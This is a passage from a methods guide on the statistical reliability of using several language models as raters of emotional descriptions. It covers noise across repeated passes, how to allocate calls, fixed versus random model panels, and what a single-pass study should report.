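These results concern averages across items. Repeats are much more useful when a researcher is judging a single description, because the noise can't cancel across items. Suppose three models each have an SEM of 0.54. With one pass, the panel means for two descriptions have to differ by 0.86 points before noise is an unlikely explanation. Three passes lower this threshold to 0.50 and nine passes lower it to 0.29.

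Close items need repeats for the same reason. In Yorke's study, repeating the evaluation changed the outcome for 43% of the questions that an earlier run had scored as exact ties, but for only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. Kim had a model score eight similar versions of each of 39 tables three times. The same version, or the same group of tied versions, came top in all three runs for only 41% of the tables. A researcher using a model to choose the most intense of eight similar accounts of grief can expect the winner to change between runs in much the same way.

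The third case is a noisy model, which gains more from repeated passes than a consistent one does. By the formula for the reliability of an average, averaging three passes raises a test-retest reliability of 0.33 to 0.60, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. Yagubyan found that 11 repeats were enough on average for a stable majority vote, but that the questions where the model was least consistent needed 15.

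Because noise varies between items, giving every item the same number of repeats wastes calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) shows that the largest error across items is minimized when each item's share of the calls is proportional to its noise variance. If two descriptions have noise variances of 0.1 and 0.5 and the researcher can make 12 calls, the first should get 2 and the second 10. Both averages then have an error variance of 0.05.

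Nobody knows the variances in advance, so Saha and colleagues' method starts with about 20 calls per item and then sends further calls wherever the estimated error is largest. They tested it on 1,000 chatbot answers, drawing from 30 stored scores for each, and report that it needs about half as many calls as equal allocation. Allocating 50,000 calls this way gave a smaller maximum error than 100,000 allocated equally in four of eight comparisons and a larger one in the other four, so "about half" is a fair summary. But 50,000 calls is 50 per answer, far more than most studies of descriptions could make.

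A smaller study could run two or three passes and then repeat only the items whose scores changed, but it would miss some noisy items. With model C's earlier probabilities for D2, three passes would all return the same score about 20% of the time, making D2 look stable. A safer approach is to give extra passes to the items whose scores matter most, such as those near a cut-off.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this kind of allocation to several models with different costs and gives less noisy scores more weight. This weighting is risky for subjective ratings because a model that always underrates numbness by two points has no noise and would dominate the average.

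Repeated passes do not add items to a study, so a statistical test must not count them as extra items. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that returns identical results every time. The repeats add no information, but if the test treats them as independent, a researcher can make the p-value as small as they like by adding more. The simplest safeguard is to average the passes for each description and analyse the averages.

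### This panel or capable models in general

How much repeated passes can help also depends on whether a study draws conclusions about only its own panel or about other models too. If the three models are the instrument, the researcher treats them as fixed, and their tendencies to rate particular items higher or lower are part of what the panel measures. If they stand in for capable models in general, the researcher treats them as random, and those tendencies are error because three other models would have had different ones.

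In Kishore's example, treating the models as fixed raises the coefficient for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98 without changing the scores. The higher figure supports only the claim that these three models would rate the requests similarly with other wordings and in other passes.

This distinction limits what repeated passes can show. For a fixed panel, enough passes will separate any two descriptions whose average scores really differ. But suppose each model has a persistent bias on each description that typically raises or lowers its score by half a point, independently of the other models. With three models, two panel means would then have to differ by at least 0.80 points to support a conclusion about models in general, however many passes the researcher ran.

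Researchers disagree about whether models are normally a fixed set or a sample from a larger population. The study of Chinese writing treated its seven models as a sample. Messing treats models as fixed, since researchers usually choose them deliberately, but his confidence intervals still allow for a change of models. He acknowledges that these intervals are too wide for conclusions about one fixed panel.

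Both choices have problems. A conclusion about a fixed panel is hard to check once a developer withdraws one of the models, and to draw one about capable models in general, the researcher has to say which models count as capable. On MT-Bench, Anand found that the reliability of a single model with unlimited questions was at most 0.60 across all nine of his models, which included an outdated one and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models, the limit was 0.80. Real models also share errors, as the effective number of raters shows, and under the random treatment a shared error counts as agreement.

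For most studies of descriptions, treating the models as fixed is easier to defend, provided that the researcher writes "these three models rated" and not "language models rate". A researcher who wants to draw a conclusion about language models in general can at least leave out one model at a time and check whether the result holds.

### What a single-pass study can claim

A researcher can use a single pass of ratings to compare the average intensity of two groups of descriptions. The standard error is calculated from the variation between scores, which already includes noise, so the confidence interval accounts for that noise. However, the researcher can't tell from a single pass how much of the interval's width is due to noise.

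| Claim | What one pass by three models provides |
|---|---|
| One group of descriptions scores higher on average | A valid standard error, with noise included |
| The models rate the descriptions consistently | An ICC that counts noise as disagreement |
| The panel's averages would repeat in a second pass | A minimum estimate, from ICC(3,k) |
| D3 is more intense than D2 | Support only if the gap is large |
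| Model C has an unusual view of numbness | No support, since its score may be noise |

ICC(3,k) gives a minimum in the third row because it counts both views and noise as error, but only noise can change between identical passes. The example panel's value of 0.96 suggests its averages would repeat well, although four descriptions are far too few to be sure.

All of these claims are conditional on the prompt used. With a single wording, the prompt's effects on particular items look like real differences between the items. In Kishore's example, a researcher with one prompt and three models would calculate an ICC(3,k) of about 0.91, but the coefficient that allows for other wordings is 0.87. The error can be larger for an average score. Messing examined models' choices between chatbot answers, using the average over three model raters and five prompts as the benchmark. With 2,000 comparisons,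 a nominal 95% interval based on one rater and one prompt contained that average 78% of the time. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons, because a larger sample narrows the interval around one rater's biased answer.

A researcher can estimate the noise by running a second pass on only a random subset of the items. For each model, the noise variance is half the average squared difference between the two passes. If model C scored the four example descriptions 4, 6, 6 and 7 in one pass and 4, 5, 6 and 7 in the next, the average squared difference would be 0.25, so the noise variance would be 0.125 and the SEM 0.35 points. A usable estimate would need many more items.

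The second pass must use exactly the same instructions. In Yorke's study, the share of outcomes that changed on a repeat ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% across eight versions of the instructions. The more repeatable versions also produced different outcomes from the original. When GPT-4.1 returned a verdict without reasoning, only 5.6% of outcomes changed between runs, but 41.6% differed from those under the original instructions, mostly because it declared many more ties.

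Researchers should also check that the second pass produced new responses. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the models look perfectly consistent. He discovered this because he had recorded each response's ID number.

### What it should report

Readers often can't tell whether a study used one pass or several. Anand examined 227 papers that used model raters to compare systems and found that about 20% stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation, while fewer than half reported any uncertainty. A single-pass study can avoid most of the problem by reporting:

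- that it used one pass, and the results of any partial second pass
- the full prompt, the scale, the exact model versions, the dates and the sampling settings
- how many replies contained no usable score and how the researcher handled them
- each model's average and spread, and the ICC with its form and confidence interval
- whether the conclusions cover only these models or others as well
- a comparison with human scores for some of the items, including a test for length bias

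Much of this list follows Kishore's, which also includes the raw outputs. Studies with repeated passes should also report the change in the average and the share of items whose scores changed. Yorke recommends reporting both because the average may barely move while a fifth of the outcomes change. Messing points out that an interval based only on repeats is a lower bound on the uncertainty, because it leaves out the choice of items, prompts and models.

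### How to read a difference of 0.3 points

After one pass, a difference of 0.3 between two individual descriptions is almost meaningless. With three models and whole-number scores, the panel's average moves in steps of a third of a point, so a difference of about 0.3 amounts to one model changing its score by one point. The example panel would need about nine passes to distinguish two such descriptions, and the result would hold only for those three models.

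A difference of 0.3 points between the average scores of two groups of descriptions can be meaningful. Suppose one model scores two groups of 100 different descriptions, with an SD of 1.2 in each group. The averages have to differ by about 0.33 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so 0.3 is slightly too small. A second pass on all the descriptions would lower the threshold only to 0.32. Using the same number of calls to score 100 more descriptions per group would lower it to 0.24, and a difference of 0.3 would then be large enough.

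Published results are often about this small. Anand converted 60 reported improvements in average scores to a scale from 0 to 5 and found a median of 0.28 points. The smallest differences that his benchmarks could detect with one model rater ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Those thresholds are probably too high for a current panel, because he included the weak and outdated models when he calculated them.

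A difference too large to be due to chance may still come from bias. In Chae and colleagues' study, an author label changed scores by 0.43 points on a 1–7 scale. If one group of descriptions is a standard deviation longer than the other, a length preference like the one Kishore simulated would by itself create a gap of 0.23 points. A researcher who finds a difference of 0.3 should check whether it remains among descriptions of similar length, and whether human readers see it too, before running another pass.
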